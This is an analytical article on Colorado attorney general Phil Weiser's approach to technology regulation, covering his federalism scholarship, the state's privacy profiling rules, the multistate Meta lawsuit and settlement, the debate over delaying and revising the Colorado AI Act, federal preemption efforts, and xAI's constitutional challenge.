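# Phil Weiser on enforcing the Colorado AI Act and state-level AI regulation

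## Weiser's ideas and enforcement record before the AI Act

Phil Weiser, a Democrat, has been attorney general of Colorado since 2019 and won the election for governor on 3 November 2026. In 2024 the state passed the Colorado AI Act, a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, and gave Weiser's office the sole power to enforce it. Weiser called the law "really problematic" and asked legislators to delay it. They repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect, and his office has been writing the rules for its replacement, which applies from 1 January 2027. As governor, he will sign or veto any further changes to the new law.

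Weiser had been writing about the regulation of new technology for about twenty years before he became Colorado's attorney general. The biographical note in his *Developing a True North for Regulating AI* (2025), the text of a September 2024 speech, outlines his career. He clerked for a federal appeals judge in Denver and for Justices Byron White and Ruth Bader Ginsburg of the US Supreme Court. He advised on telecommunications at the Justice Department under President Clinton, and under President Obama he was a deputy assistant attorney general and a senior adviser on technology and innovation at the White House. He was also a professor and dean at the University of Colorado Law School, where he founded the Silicon Flatirons Center, which brings together lawyers, engineers and entrepreneurs.

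A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer. Colorado's attorney general usually acts against technology companies under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, a general law on unfair and deceptive trade practices. Under the act, the attorney general can sue a company for money penalties and a court order to stop a practice. The act can be applied to a new technology without a new statute, since a false claim about a product is deceptive whatever technology the product uses. The office can write binding rules only when a statute directs it to, as the Colorado Privacy Act of 2021 did. Because the large technology companies operate in every state, attorneys general often pool their staff and evidence and sue together.

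### States and agencies as experimenters

Weiser's early articles are about telephones, but they address a question that later arose over AI, namely how far states should go their own way on a national technology. They concern cooperative federalism, in which Congress sets a policy and state agencies carry it out and adapt it. Under the older model, dual federalism, the federal government and the states have separate spheres. Weiser (2001), in *Towards a Constitutional Architecture for Cooperative Federalism*, pointed out that Congress repeatedly chose cooperative federalism while judges continued to praise dual federalism. That left open where a state agency gets its authority to apply federal law, how the arrangement fits with the rule that Congress may not order states to run its programs, and whether state officials may administer a federal statute without federal supervision. Weiser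 wanted the courts to settle these questions in favour of cooperative federalism, on terms that respect the states' autonomy and let them opt out.

His main example was the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened local telephone service to competition and left state commissions to settle many of the terms on which new companies could use existing companies' networks. In *Federal Common Law, Cooperative Federalism, and the Enforcement of the Telecom Act*, Weiser (2001) described the Act as the most ambitious cooperative program so far and worked out how federal courts should coordinate with the regulators. He had argued in an earlier article that courts should defer to state commissions' interpretations of the Act. He accepted that one federal statute could then mean different things in different states. He saw this variation as largely the aim, because it allowed states to try different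 models.

The same feature is a burden for companies that operate nationally. After the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) widened the states' role, the Cato Institute's *Will "States' Rights" Derail Telecom Deregulation?* complained that 51 separate agencies now had more authority over national carriers, and argued that states' rights must be weighed against interstate commerce. Cato was criticizing the FCC, not Weiser, but the complaint applies well to his theory. The Texas Public Policy Foundation recounts the opposite worry among advocates of state sovereignty, that cooperative federalism disguises federal power over the states. A defender of Weiser's position can answer Cato that Congress has already set the framework in a cooperative program, so states vary only the details. That answer is fair for telephones but much weaker for privacy or AI, where Colorado legislated without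 any general federal statute to adapt.

Weiser's later article, *Entrepreneurial Administration* (*Boston University Law Review*, 2017), is about agencies rather than states. It proposes a process he called earned regulatory authority. An agency, or even a private body, tries something that no statute specifically ordered. The legislature watches how it goes, then embraces, revises, rejects or merely tolerates it. In the textbook account, by contrast, a legislature gives an agency a task, the agency writes rules or decides cases, and courts check the result. Weiser thought this account a poor description of how good agencies work and a poor guide for regulating technologies that change quickly.

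Weiser's first example is Energy Star, the label for efficient appliances. The Environmental Protection Agency started it under a vague phrase in a clean air law, and Congress wrote it into statute only in 2005. The LEED standard for green buildings came from the US Green Building Council, a private organisation that at first had only moral authority. Some municipalities later adopted rules that refer to the standard. Weiser also liked schemes in which an agency keeps the final say but leaves the daily work to others. The FCC relies on private frequency coordinators to check that a new radio licence will not interfere with existing users, and local engineers sort out most problems among themselves. A footnote mentions the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded in 2016, as a similar private attempt to develop best practice.

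Two further points in the article bear on his later work as an enforcer. Weiser used drug approval to illustrate the problem with regulators putting all their effort into the period before a product reaches the market. Approval is slow and expensive, and a drug can stay on sale after evidence of unexpected harm appears. He was also uneasy about regulators who rely on threats. An agency may open an investigation just to pressure a company into complying, but if it is unwilling to take formal action, companies will notice and the agency will lose credibility.

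Weiser raised the concern that an experiment might give only the appearance of oversight, and his article contains some of the best evidence for it. He cited a study of Responsible Care, a program in which chemical companies promised to behave well and faced no explicit sanctions if they did not. The program attracted a disproportionate number of poor performers, and its members improved no faster than other companies. Federal auditors also obtained Energy Star certifications with unverified test results, after which the agencies running that program moved to independent testing. Weiser concluded that private standards seldom work without effective public oversight, though he allowed exceptions. To the objection that industry could capture such programs, he replied that ordinary regulation is also open to capture, and that a program involving many kinds of people may be less so.

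That reply is plausible, but the article's four case studies can't establish it. Weiser counts three of them as successes, but they were chosen to illustrate an idea, so they provide little evidence of how often such experiments fail. He conceded that the case for experiment is weaker where a failure would do great harm, as in nuclear safety. The Regulatory Review's *Should We Run Agencies More Like Businesses?* (2017) presented the article as advice to imitate Silicon Valley, which is accurate but leaves out these concessions.

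### The privacy rules and the first advice on AI

The Colorado Privacy Act gives residents rights over the personal data that businesses hold about them, and it made Weiser's office responsible for writing the detailed rules. Weiser says the office consulted widely and avoided detailed requirements tied to current technology, partly so that companies could comply with Colorado's law and other states' laws at the same time. Businesses must get a person's consent before using sensitive data, such as health or biometric information. In enforcing the act, the office used a cure period, a set time in which a business may fix a violation before the attorney general can act on it.

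The rules took effect on 1 July 2023. The part most relevant to AI covers profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person or predict something about them. People may opt out of profiling used in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those on lending, housing, insurance, education or health care. The strength of that right depends on the level of human involvement in the decision, and the rules distinguish three levels.

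Suppose a lender's software scores a loan applicant on her income, debts and payment history, and her score falls below the lender's cut-off. If the software rejects her and no employee looks at the case, the processing is *solely automated*. She may opt out, and the lender must honour the request, which in practice means judging her application without the profile. If a loan officer instead opens the file, sees the score and confirms the rejection with a click, the rules call the processing *human reviewed*. She has the same right to opt out, because the officer did not meaningfully consider the data or the result.

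At the *human involved* level, the officer reads the application, weighs the score against, say, a recent pay rise, and has the authority to approve the loan despite the score. The lender may then refuse the applicant's request to opt out of the profiling. If it does, it must tell her what decision the profiling is used for, what categories of data go into it, and what part the human plays. It must also explain in plain language how the logic works and tell her how she can correct or delete the data.

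A business therefore has a reason to put a real person in charge, which is presumably the purpose of the rules. The word "meaningful" is hard to apply, because an officer with two hundred files a day may have the authority to overrule the software but no time to use it. The lender's written procedures would not show whether its processing was human reviewed or human involved, so an enforcer would have to look at how the officers spend their day.

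The rules also require a data protection assessment where profiling carries foreseeable risks such as unfair treatment, unlawful disparate impact on a group, or financial injury, even if no one has been harmed. In the loan case, before it began profiling, the lender would have to describe the scoring system's data and logic, how it uses the scores, how far employees are involved, how it tests the system for fairness, and its safeguards. It would have to review the assessment at least once a year and give it to the attorney general on request.

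In practice, most lenders would be exempt from these rules, because the Act does not apply to financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, an older federal law on financial privacy. The Act's definition of a consumer also leaves out job applicants. The three levels therefore applied to little of the lending and hiring that the Colorado AI Act would address a year later.

Less than three weeks before the rules took effect, Weiser gave the federal government similar advice about AI. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration had asked how to hold AI systems accountable. The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Phil Weiser urges federal agency to prioritize transparent, risk-based approach* (2023) announced a joint comment from 23 attorneys general. Weiser led it with his counterparts from Connecticut, Tennessee and Virginia,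 the last two of them Republicans. The attorneys general asked for transparency, reliable testing and assessment, and enforcement after the fact. They wanted the heaviest oversight for high-risk uses, especially where AI makes or informs decisions with legal or other significant effects on people.

In Weiser's later, more specific summary of the comment, a risk-based approach would treat a decision about medical treatment differently from a choice of entertainment. It would also treat a system that makes suggestions to a human as less risky than one that decides by itself, which is the idea behind the three levels in the privacy rules. The attorneys general also saw possible benefits in impact assessments (documented reviews of a system's purpose, risks and safeguards) and in outside audits of high-risk systems. So in 2023 Weiser favoured some paperwork in advance for the riskiest systems,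 and lawsuits afterwards against those that did harm. The comment did not specify how much paperwork to require or from whom, and he later disagreed with parts of the Colorado AI Act on that question.

### The case against Meta

Weiser's biggest test of enforcement after the fact has been the states' lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In November 2021, after press reports that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers, a bipartisan group of attorneys general that included Colorado's announced a joint investigation, according to The San Juan Daily Star. On 24 October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court, and nine more attorneys general filed their own suits. MSU Denver's *Lawsuits accuse Facebook, Instagram of targeting children* named Weiser as a co-leader of the joint suit, but his office has since written that he led the coalition.

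The states alleged that Meta used endlessly scrolling feeds, frequent alerts, and algorithms to keep children on its apps for as long as possible. According to The Spokesman-Review's *41 states sue Meta, claiming Instagram, Facebook are addictive, harm kids*, the 233-page federal complaint also accused the company of misleading users about its safety features and about how common harmful content was. The states relied on their ordinary consumer protection laws and added a claim under the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which forbids companies to collect data from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

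Meta denied the allegations. Its policy bars children under 13, though some get in with a false date of birth, and it pointed to the protections it had added for teenagers over the years. It also tried to keep the case from going to trial, partly by invoking Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for what their users post. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser issues statement at start of trial against Meta* (2026), the court let the main claims about addictive design and failure to warn go forward in 2025, and in June 2026 it refused to rule for Meta without a trial. In August, a court dismissed Meta's appeal based on Section 230, according to the California Attorney General (2026).

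The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and Weiser spoke outside the court that day. The day before, he had said in a statement that Meta knew its platforms could harm young people and kept them hooked because more time online meant more money. Lawyers from California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presented the case. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers would decide it, with an eight-person jury serving only to advise her, according to Tech Policy Press' *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*.

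The parties settled on 26 August, in the trial's second week, and the judge entered the agreement as a consent judgment the same day. Some of the trial evidence had been damaging to Meta. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that the company consistently put profit before safety. The Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026) reports that the states showed a product design director a slide from a 2023 presentation he had co-written on how to respond to regulation. The slide read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." But there was no verdict, and Meta denied liability in the agreement, so Weiser claimed more than the company had conceded when he welcomed its decision "to accept responsibility".

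The terms are still substantial. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day across the two apps for the first five years, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and no notifications during school hours. They can also choose a feed that no algorithm has personalised, according to Ruwitch's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). This term most directly addresses the claim about algorithms. An independent auditor will check how Meta carries out the changes. The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026) calls the time limit a "hard cap". This overstates it, because a parent can lift the limit, and Gonzalez Rogers asked what would happen to teenagers whose parents cannot or will not keep watch.

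The settlement's headline figure is about $17 billion over ten years, of which Colorado expects close to $615 million. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, explain that about $5.3 billion of the total depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and paying a matching sum between them. Meta owes the rest regardless, which is roughly $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The changes to the apps probably matter more than the payment for a company that has at times preferred to pay the fine.

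Hundreds of school districts and individuals have similar claims pending against Meta and other platforms, and the next trial before Gonzalez Rogers is due in February 2027. The states' dispute with Meta is over unless the company breaks the terms. The states won changes to a product's design using general consumer law and a federal privacy statute from the 1990s, without a new law on algorithms, which is a good argument for the kind of enforcement Weiser prefers. But it took them nearly five years from the start of the investigation, and children were using the apps throughout.

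## The 2024 AI Act and Weiser's case for delay

The Colorado AI Act covered hiring and lending, which the state's privacy rules had mostly left out. It also required companies to do a good deal of work before anyone had complained of harm, a requirement Weiser came to object to. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) dates the bill's introduction to 10 April 2024, and both chambers had passed it by 8 May. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on 17 May. The lead sponsor was Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate, who had also sponsored the Colorado Privacy Act.

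### What the Act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people because of their age, race, sex, disability or another protected trait. The Act placed duties on developers, which make AI systems, and on deployers, which use them to make decisions about people. Almost all the duties concerned "high-risk" systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about a Colorado resident. Consequential decisions were those about education, jobs, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

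A "substantial factor" was any AI output that helped make the decision and could have changed its result. Unlike the privacy rules, the Act made no exception for meaningful human involvement, so a system could be high-risk even if a careful human made the final decision.

Companies' basic duty under the Act was to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Because companies could not easily know in advance what a court would consider reasonable, the Act required courts to presume that a company had taken reasonable care if it had met the Act's specific requirements and any rules from the attorney general, unless the attorney general showed otherwise. A company also had a defence if it found and fixed a violation through its own testing, an internal review or feedback from users, and otherwise followed a recognised framework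 for managing AI risks.

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and a Colorado warehouse business with 400 employees buys it. The Act would have required the developer to tell the employer what the tool was for, how people might misuse it, what kind of data it was trained on, and how the developer had tested it for discrimination. If most of the training data came from people hired in their twenties, the developer would have had to disclose the risk to older applicants. It would also have had to publish a summary of the high-risk systems it sold and how it managed their risks, though it could have withheld trade secrets.

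The employer then needed a risk-management program that set out the people and procedures it relied on to find and reduce discrimination. It also had to complete an impact assessment of the tool, including how the tool's performance was measured and how the employer planned to monitor it. The employer had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification.

If a 58-year-old woman applied for a job and an AI system would play a substantial part in the decision, the Act required the employer to tell her so beforehand and describe the system in plain language. If the tool ranked her 180th out of 200 and the recruiter interviewed only the top 20, the employer had to give her the main reasons with the rejection, including how far the tool had contributed, what type of data it had processed and where the data came from. If the tool had misread a date and given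 her a five-year gap in employment, she could correct the error. She could also appeal, and a human had to review the appeal if that was technically feasible.

The employer had 90 days to notify the attorney general if it later discovered that the tool was ranking older applicants lower. After receiving a credible report of the problem, the developer also had 90 days to warn the attorney general and every other customer it knew of, so one employer's discovery could have protected applicants at many others.

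An employer with 30 staff could have skipped the risk-management program, the impact assessment and the public statement about its systems, though small developers had no such exemption. To qualify, the employer had to use the tool as the developer intended, avoid training it on the employer's own data, and pass on any suitable assessment from the developer. It still had to give applicants notice, reasons and a chance to appeal.

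Only Weiser's office could enforce the Act. Each violation was an unfair trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, punishable by a fine of up to $20,000, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). A rejected applicant could not sue under the Act but kept her rights under older discrimination laws. Companies did not have to file their impact assessments, but the office could demand them. The office could also write rules on the contents of the assessments, notices and programs, though the statute did not require it to.

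### Weiser's turn against the law

Weiser initially praised the Act. In a press release dated 4 June 2024 on a sponsor's campaign site, he said it "sets a new standard for AI governance" (Manny for Colorado, *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law*, 2024). Nine days later he joined Polis and Rodriguez in an open letter promising to revise it. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the three acknowledged the law needed "additional clarity" and "improvements".

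They wanted a narrower definition of high-risk systems and more focus on developers than on the companies using their products. They proposed replacing advance disclosure with the attorney general's usual investigations after the fact, and replacing consumers' right of appeal with a right to complain to Weiser's office or the state's civil rights commission. They also promised to keep Colorado attractive to technology companies and said they were open to delaying the law. These changes would have removed most of what the Act offered the warehouse applicant. She could have complained to the state, but no one would have had to tell her that software had ranked her.

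In the September 2024 speech, Weiser contrasted the precautionary principle, which he associated with the European Union, with the harm principle. Under the precautionary principle, regulators restrict a technology while its effects are uncertain, and in the extreme case they forbid even testing it. Under the harm principle, they ask whether its harms exceed its benefits. His model was the Obama administration's 2011 guidance on nanotechnology, which called for using the best scientific evidence to weigh harms against benefits and for rules flexible enough to change with that evidence.

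The Colorado AI Act was hardly precautionary in this sense, since it banned no system and required no official approval before a company used one. Weiser's argument about costs was more useful. He thought the state should not add disclosure duties if existing safeguards were good enough and the new duties would cost consumers more than they were worth. He did not estimate the costs or the benefits.

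Weiser suggested that anyone drafting an AI law should ask how it defines AI, whether general laws already deal with the problem, whether established companies would gain at the expense of new ones, and whether a state acting alone would drive work elsewhere.

Weiser feared that a careless AI law would regulate software in general. The Act's definition of AI gives this concern some support, because it covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions. But a company that used AI to plan delivery routes would have had few or no duties, since most applied only when a consequential decision was involved. In the Colorado Attorney General's *Towards Effective AI Governance* (2025), Weiser complained that the law did not distinguish effectively between high-risk and low-risk uses. That criticism goes too far, although the term "substantial factor"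 was vague enough to worry a cautious company.

As an example of general law at work, Weiser cited a 2023 case in which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau acted against Citigroup for discriminating against Armenian American credit applicants. The bureau relied on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which dates from the 1970s. But that law already requires lenders to give rejected applicants reasons, so the case provides little evidence of how well enforcement works without disclosure. Weiser's account of the history of internet privacy also complicates his argument. Robert Pitofsky, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission in the 1990s, first wanted websites to publish their privacy policies and face action if they broke them. After several years he concluded that the country needed a more comprehensive privacy regime.

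Weiser's concerns about new companies and about acting alone are stronger. A five-person startup selling a hiring tool would have had to produce the same documents as a large software company. Other states did not follow Colorado. By May 2025, a similar bill in Connecticut had stalled after the governor threatened a veto, and Virginia's governor had vetoed another, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). The evidence that companies would leave Colorado was weaker and consisted mostly of warnings from the industry.

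In the speech, Weiser also distinguished between developers and deployers, which mattered most in the later dispute. He argued that broad duties on deployers could fall on almost every organisation in the state, because so much ordinary software now contains AI, while developers could reasonably assess the risks of their products' intended uses. Yet his example of AI causing serious harm involved a deployer. Dutch tax authorities used a self-learning model to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused as many as 26,000 parents. Weiser blamed a flawed algorithm and the lack of human oversight or risk assessment. Although a better algorithm might have helped, only the tax authorities could have provided the oversight.

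### The testimony of May 2025

Rodriguez introduced a bill to revise the Act, SB 25-318, on 28 April 2025, nine days before the legislative session ended. The bill would have removed the duty of reasonable care, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*. The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations* reports that the bill would also have narrowed the right of appeal, given small businesses more exemptions, and ended the duty to report risks to the attorney general unprompted. Weiser's office would have begun enforcement on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections (SB25-318)*.

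Weiser (2025) still called the bill inadequate in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, his written testimony for the committee hearing on 5 May. He suggested that deployers might begin by disclosing that they used AI in consequential decisions, without having to do costly impact assessments. Developers would do the assessments, after more thought about what these should contain. He wanted to exempt startups, including those that had raised at most $10 million, earned at most $5 million in revenue and existed for at most five years. If legislators could not fix the law in the days remaining, he recommended delaying it by a year.

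Weiser ended by warning that the duties on deployers would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department. The concern had some basis, because the Act would have covered a very large number of employers, landlords, schools and clinics, and his office was the only enforcer. In his 2017 article he had warned that companies stop taking a regulator seriously if it is unwilling to act. But the office could have chosen its cases, and the drafters had already reduced its work. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer, recalls in Regulatory Oversight Podcast's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026) that they dropped a suggestion to make companies file every assessment with the state, partly because the office would have needed staff to read them all. Weiser did not say how many cases he expected or how many lawyers he would need.

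His proposals would also have allowed some AI tools to be used without anyone checking them for discrimination. If the warehouse company had bought its ranking tool from a three-year-old startup with $4 million in revenue, the startup would have been exempt as a young company and the employer as a deployer. Applicants would still have learned that the employer used AI.

By August, Weiser was blunter. At a conference in Denver he called the law "really problematic". According to Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025), he said the bill had moved so quickly that even he, "as an expert in this area", had not been "read in, or brought in, or engaged".

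None of the sponsors appears to have disputed this publicly. However, the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB24-205* (2024) shows that Jeff Riester of Weiser's department testified on the bill before a House committee on 4 May 2024, four days before it passed, and took a neutral position. The sponsors may well have failed to consult Weiser himself, and four weeks was a short time for a law of this size, but his department knew about the bill and had a chance to object.

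### The argument for disclosure first

The Act's supporters thought Weiser's preferred method could not work by itself. According to The Colorado Sun, Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's main labour federation, told the May 2025 hearing that companies were already using AI on workers and consumers without telling them when or how. Forseth had opposed the bill in 2024 but welcomed it once it became law. Labour and consumer groups wanted people to know when an AI system was making an important decision about them and to be able to appeal it. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, urged legislators to keep the Act's protections.

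Rodriguez described the Act as mainly a disclosure and transparency law with some risk assessments added. He told the Regulatory Oversight Podcast that he struggled to understand the industry's resistance, because the law was "really asking them to try". He thought that AI systems would inevitably make mistakes, and that the presumption and the defence protected companies that looked for those mistakes and corrected them.

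The warehouse applicant's case shows why disclosure matters to enforcement. Without the Act, she gets a short rejection email and doesn't know that software ranked her. Even if she suspects it, she can't see a pattern from her own case, because the evidence is in the employer's records of all 200 applicants. Weiser's office could demand those records, but it would first need a reason to suspect the employer. The investigation of Meta began after press reports about what the company knew, and few journalists will look into a warehouse's hiring software.

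In June 2024 Weiser and his co-signatories wanted to replace advance disclosure, but by May 2025 he was suggesting it as the first duty for deployers. In his September 2025 speech, he said a good federal law would require companies to disclose which decisions AI powers, what data informs them and how people can challenge them. Those requirements are close to the rights the Act gave the applicant. The sponsors had the better argument on notice, and Weiser largely conceded it in his later position.

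The case for making deployers write impact assessments is less clear. A developer can test a tool on sample data, but it can't see how an employer will use it. Interviewing the top 20 may exclude far more older applicants than interviewing the top 60, and only the employer chooses the number. But the Act required deployers to report only what they reasonably knew or could find out, so a business that had bought a finished product might have written very little. Stauss noted that some companies prepare two risk assessments, one for outsiders and another that lawyers can keep confidential. The assessments also counted towards the presumption of reasonable care, so a company with thorough paperwork could have been harder to sue. Weiser was probably right that a yearly assessment from every deployer with 50 or more staff was too much. Requiring assessments only from large deployers, or from those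 that customise a tool with their own data, would have answered much of his objection without leaving the gap in his own plan.

### Two failed revisions

SB 25-318 failed in committee on the day Weiser testified. Rodriguez had given up on agreement and planned to offer only a delay from February to April 2026, but the Colorado Technology Association still objected. Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican, then moved to delay the law until January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25-318* (2025) records that the committee rejected his motion by four votes to three, then voted five to two to end the bill on Rodriguez's own motion.

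Later that day Weiser signed a letter with Polis, Denver's mayor Mike Johnston, US Senator Michael Bennet and two members of Congress, asking legislators to delay the law until January 2027. The letter came too late to save the bill, because the Senate would have had to vote on it twice that same day. Supporters of a delay tried again in the House late at night. Brianna Titone, one of the Act's House sponsors, objected that companies had already had plenty of time and would use more time to seek repeal, according to The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations*. The legislature repealed the Act a year later, though companies' lobbying was not the only cause.

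Polis gave the critics another chance by adding the law to the agenda of a special session on the state budget, which opened on 21 August 2025. In his order he cited "widespread agreement that changes need to be made", according to Axios' *Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session* (2025). He wanted to reduce the law's cost to government and business. Rodriguez thought the session was too short to make the changes. Weiser had said two weeks earlier that the law "needs to be fixed", and he had already asked for it to take effect in January 2027 and to place lighter duties on deployers.

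Legislators introduced four competing bills, and more than 150 lobbyists worked on them, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*. A Senate committee rejected Baisley's proposal to repeal the Act on the first day. Rodriguez's bill, SB 25B-004, would have rewritten the law around transparency and disclosure. By the evening of Sunday, 24 August, its sponsors believed they had the outline of a deal with consumer advocates and part of the technology industry.

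The deal fell apart the next morning, mainly over how far developers and deployers should be liable when their systems led to discrimination. According to The Colorado Sun, Rodriguez said that business, labour, educators and consumer advocates had come together but large technology companies would not accept the liability. Titone said the companies had demanded too much influence over the drafting. Rodriguez then cut the bill down to one change, delaying the Act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and Titone took her name off it in protest.

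Trade groups welcomed the delay, and the prospect of one may have helped defeat revision. Companies that disliked the compromise could expect a postponement if they refused it, so they had little to lose by holding out. Weiser's repeated calls for more time may have strengthened that expectation, although he wanted the time for negotiation. He got a five-month delay instead of the eleven months he had asked for, and none of the changes to deployers' duties. On 30 September he renewed his call to revise the law, with the next regular session due to open in January.

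## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

While Weiser was asking Colorado's legislators to delay the AI Act, Republicans in Congress were trying to stop every state from enforcing such laws. In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added an amendment to the federal budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing any law on AI or automated decision-making for ten years. Congress usually sets its own rules when it preempts, or overrides, state laws, but this amendment contained none.

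On 16 May, Weiser and the attorneys general of Tennessee, New Hampshire and Vermont led a letter from 40 attorneys general asking Congress to reject the amendment. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser co-leads 40 bipartisan AGs urging Congress not to prohibit* (2025), they argued that the amendment would remove state protections against harms such as AI-made explicit material, election interference and deception, and put nothing in their place. Weiser said that a ten-year ban would be "a huge mistake" when people were only beginning to understand what AI could do.

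The amendment would have spared Weiser from enforcing a law he disliked, but it also seems broad enough to have covered the profiling rules his office had written under the Colorado Privacy Act.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban, according to Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*. Supporters then tried to put similar language in the annual defence bill. On 25 November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, warning about scams, deepfakes and harmful chatbot conversations with children and older people, according to their national association (NAAG, 2025). Congress dropped the language in December.

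### Weiser's case for a federal law

Weiser also wrote separately to the leaders of Congress. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, he wanted federal AI standards that varied with the risk of each use. If they were strong enough, he thought they should replace state rules in most areas and leave enforcement to the states. He had taken the same view of privacy in 2019, when he said the "first best solution" would be a comprehensive federal law that state attorneys general could enforce.

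This is close to the cooperative federalism of his early articles but gives the states less freedom. He had welcomed variation between states in telephone regulation, but he asked for uniform standards for AI.

He opposed a moratorium without such standards partly because of reports of chatbots that encouraged self-harm, had sexual conversations with children or posed as licensed therapists. He had recently met parents whose children had died by suicide or overdose after using social media and AI chatbots. He also pointed to the Meta case, in which the company was using Section 230 as a defence, although Congress had written it at a different time and for different purposes. He thought a broad moratorium on AI laws could likewise become an immunity for companies whose products hurt people.

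The case for preemption is serious, and Weiser accepts much of it. A developer usually sells one product nationwide, while each state can write its own definitions, notices and exemptions. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), Colorado and California will both start applying rules on automated decisions on 1 January 2027, with "vastly different thresholds" for coverage. A startup with a hiring tool must work out whether each state's law applies to it, and do so again when a third state acts. A large company can spread the legal costs over many more customers.

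Companies may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Colorado's legislators would then in effect regulate employers in Ohio, where nobody can vote them out. According to NIADA's *State AGs send letter to Congress on AI regulations*, the Trump administration argues that 50 different laws would stifle innovation. The administration also argues that the country's success in the AI race depends on removing such barriers.

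These are good arguments for a national standard, but much weaker ones for a moratorium, which removes state rules instead of setting a common one. The argument about international competition also needs evidence that state laws significantly slow American developers, and the Colorado AI Act, the administration's favourite example, never took effect.

Weiser can consistently criticise Colorado's law and defend the state's right to pass it, because a legislature can have the right to make a poor choice. He argues in his letter that states should improve bad laws rather than lose the power to pass any. In practice, however, Colorado's legislators had already failed twice to improve the Act, and companies had to prepare for it in the meantime. Weiser also told Congress that state laws risked creating a "patchwork quilt of obligations", and gave the costs of Colorado's law as an example. A member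 of Congress who wanted a weak national standard could quote much of his letter with approval. Weiser would have to answer that the standard was not "robust and protective", his condition for preemption, but he did not say in any detail what would meet that condition.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, days after Congress had dropped the ban from the defence bill. The order cites Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of a state law that might force AI models to produce false results. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes the order's main instructions. The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states whose AI laws conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The Commerce Department was to identify burdensome laws and set conditions that could deny those states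 some of the remaining money in a federal broadband program. White House advisers were to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws.

Trump's executive order did not block state AI laws, though many headlines said it had, a mistake that Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) ridiculed. Under the Constitution, federal statutes, treaties and rules that agencies write under powers granted by Congress override conflicting state laws, but an executive order only directs the federal government's own staff. The order therefore did not change the Colorado AI Act's validity, and the administration had to rely on lawsuits and threats to withhold funding. Those threats also have legal limits, because Congress controls federal spending and a state can challenge a grant condition that Congress did not authorise.

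In his letter to Congress, Weiser had written that he was dismayed by the draft order's threat to withhold money from Colorado over the AI Act, though he wanted the Act revised himself. He called such coercion unlawful and promised to go to court if the administration adopted the draft. His threat was credible, since he had filed or joined 80 lawsuits against the administration by 8 September 2026, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Defending Colorado*. But the final order only told the Commerce Department to write conditions for funding, and a state has a much stronger case once it has lost money. Weiser was the defendant in the lawsuit that followed over the AI Act.

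### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court in Denver on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the Act was due to take effect. It named him because only his office could enforce the Act. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) asked the court to declare the Act unconstitutional and forbid him to enforce it against the company. xAI argued that its chatbot, Grok, was a high-risk system under the Act because recruiters can use it to screen CVs and mortgage brokers can use it to process applications.

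The complaint quotes Weiser's "really problematic" remark and his request for a delay, and states that he had acknowledged the law was "fundamentally flawed". This was awkward for him, but it should carry little legal weight because he had called the law costly and badly designed, not unconstitutional.

xAI made six claims under four parts of the Constitution. It relied most heavily on the First Amendment, arguing that Grok's answers, and the choices it makes in training Grok, are its own speech. It said that a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force it to make Grok promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* adds that the company also objected to compulsory disclosures about how it reduces bias, and invoked its users' right to receive information.

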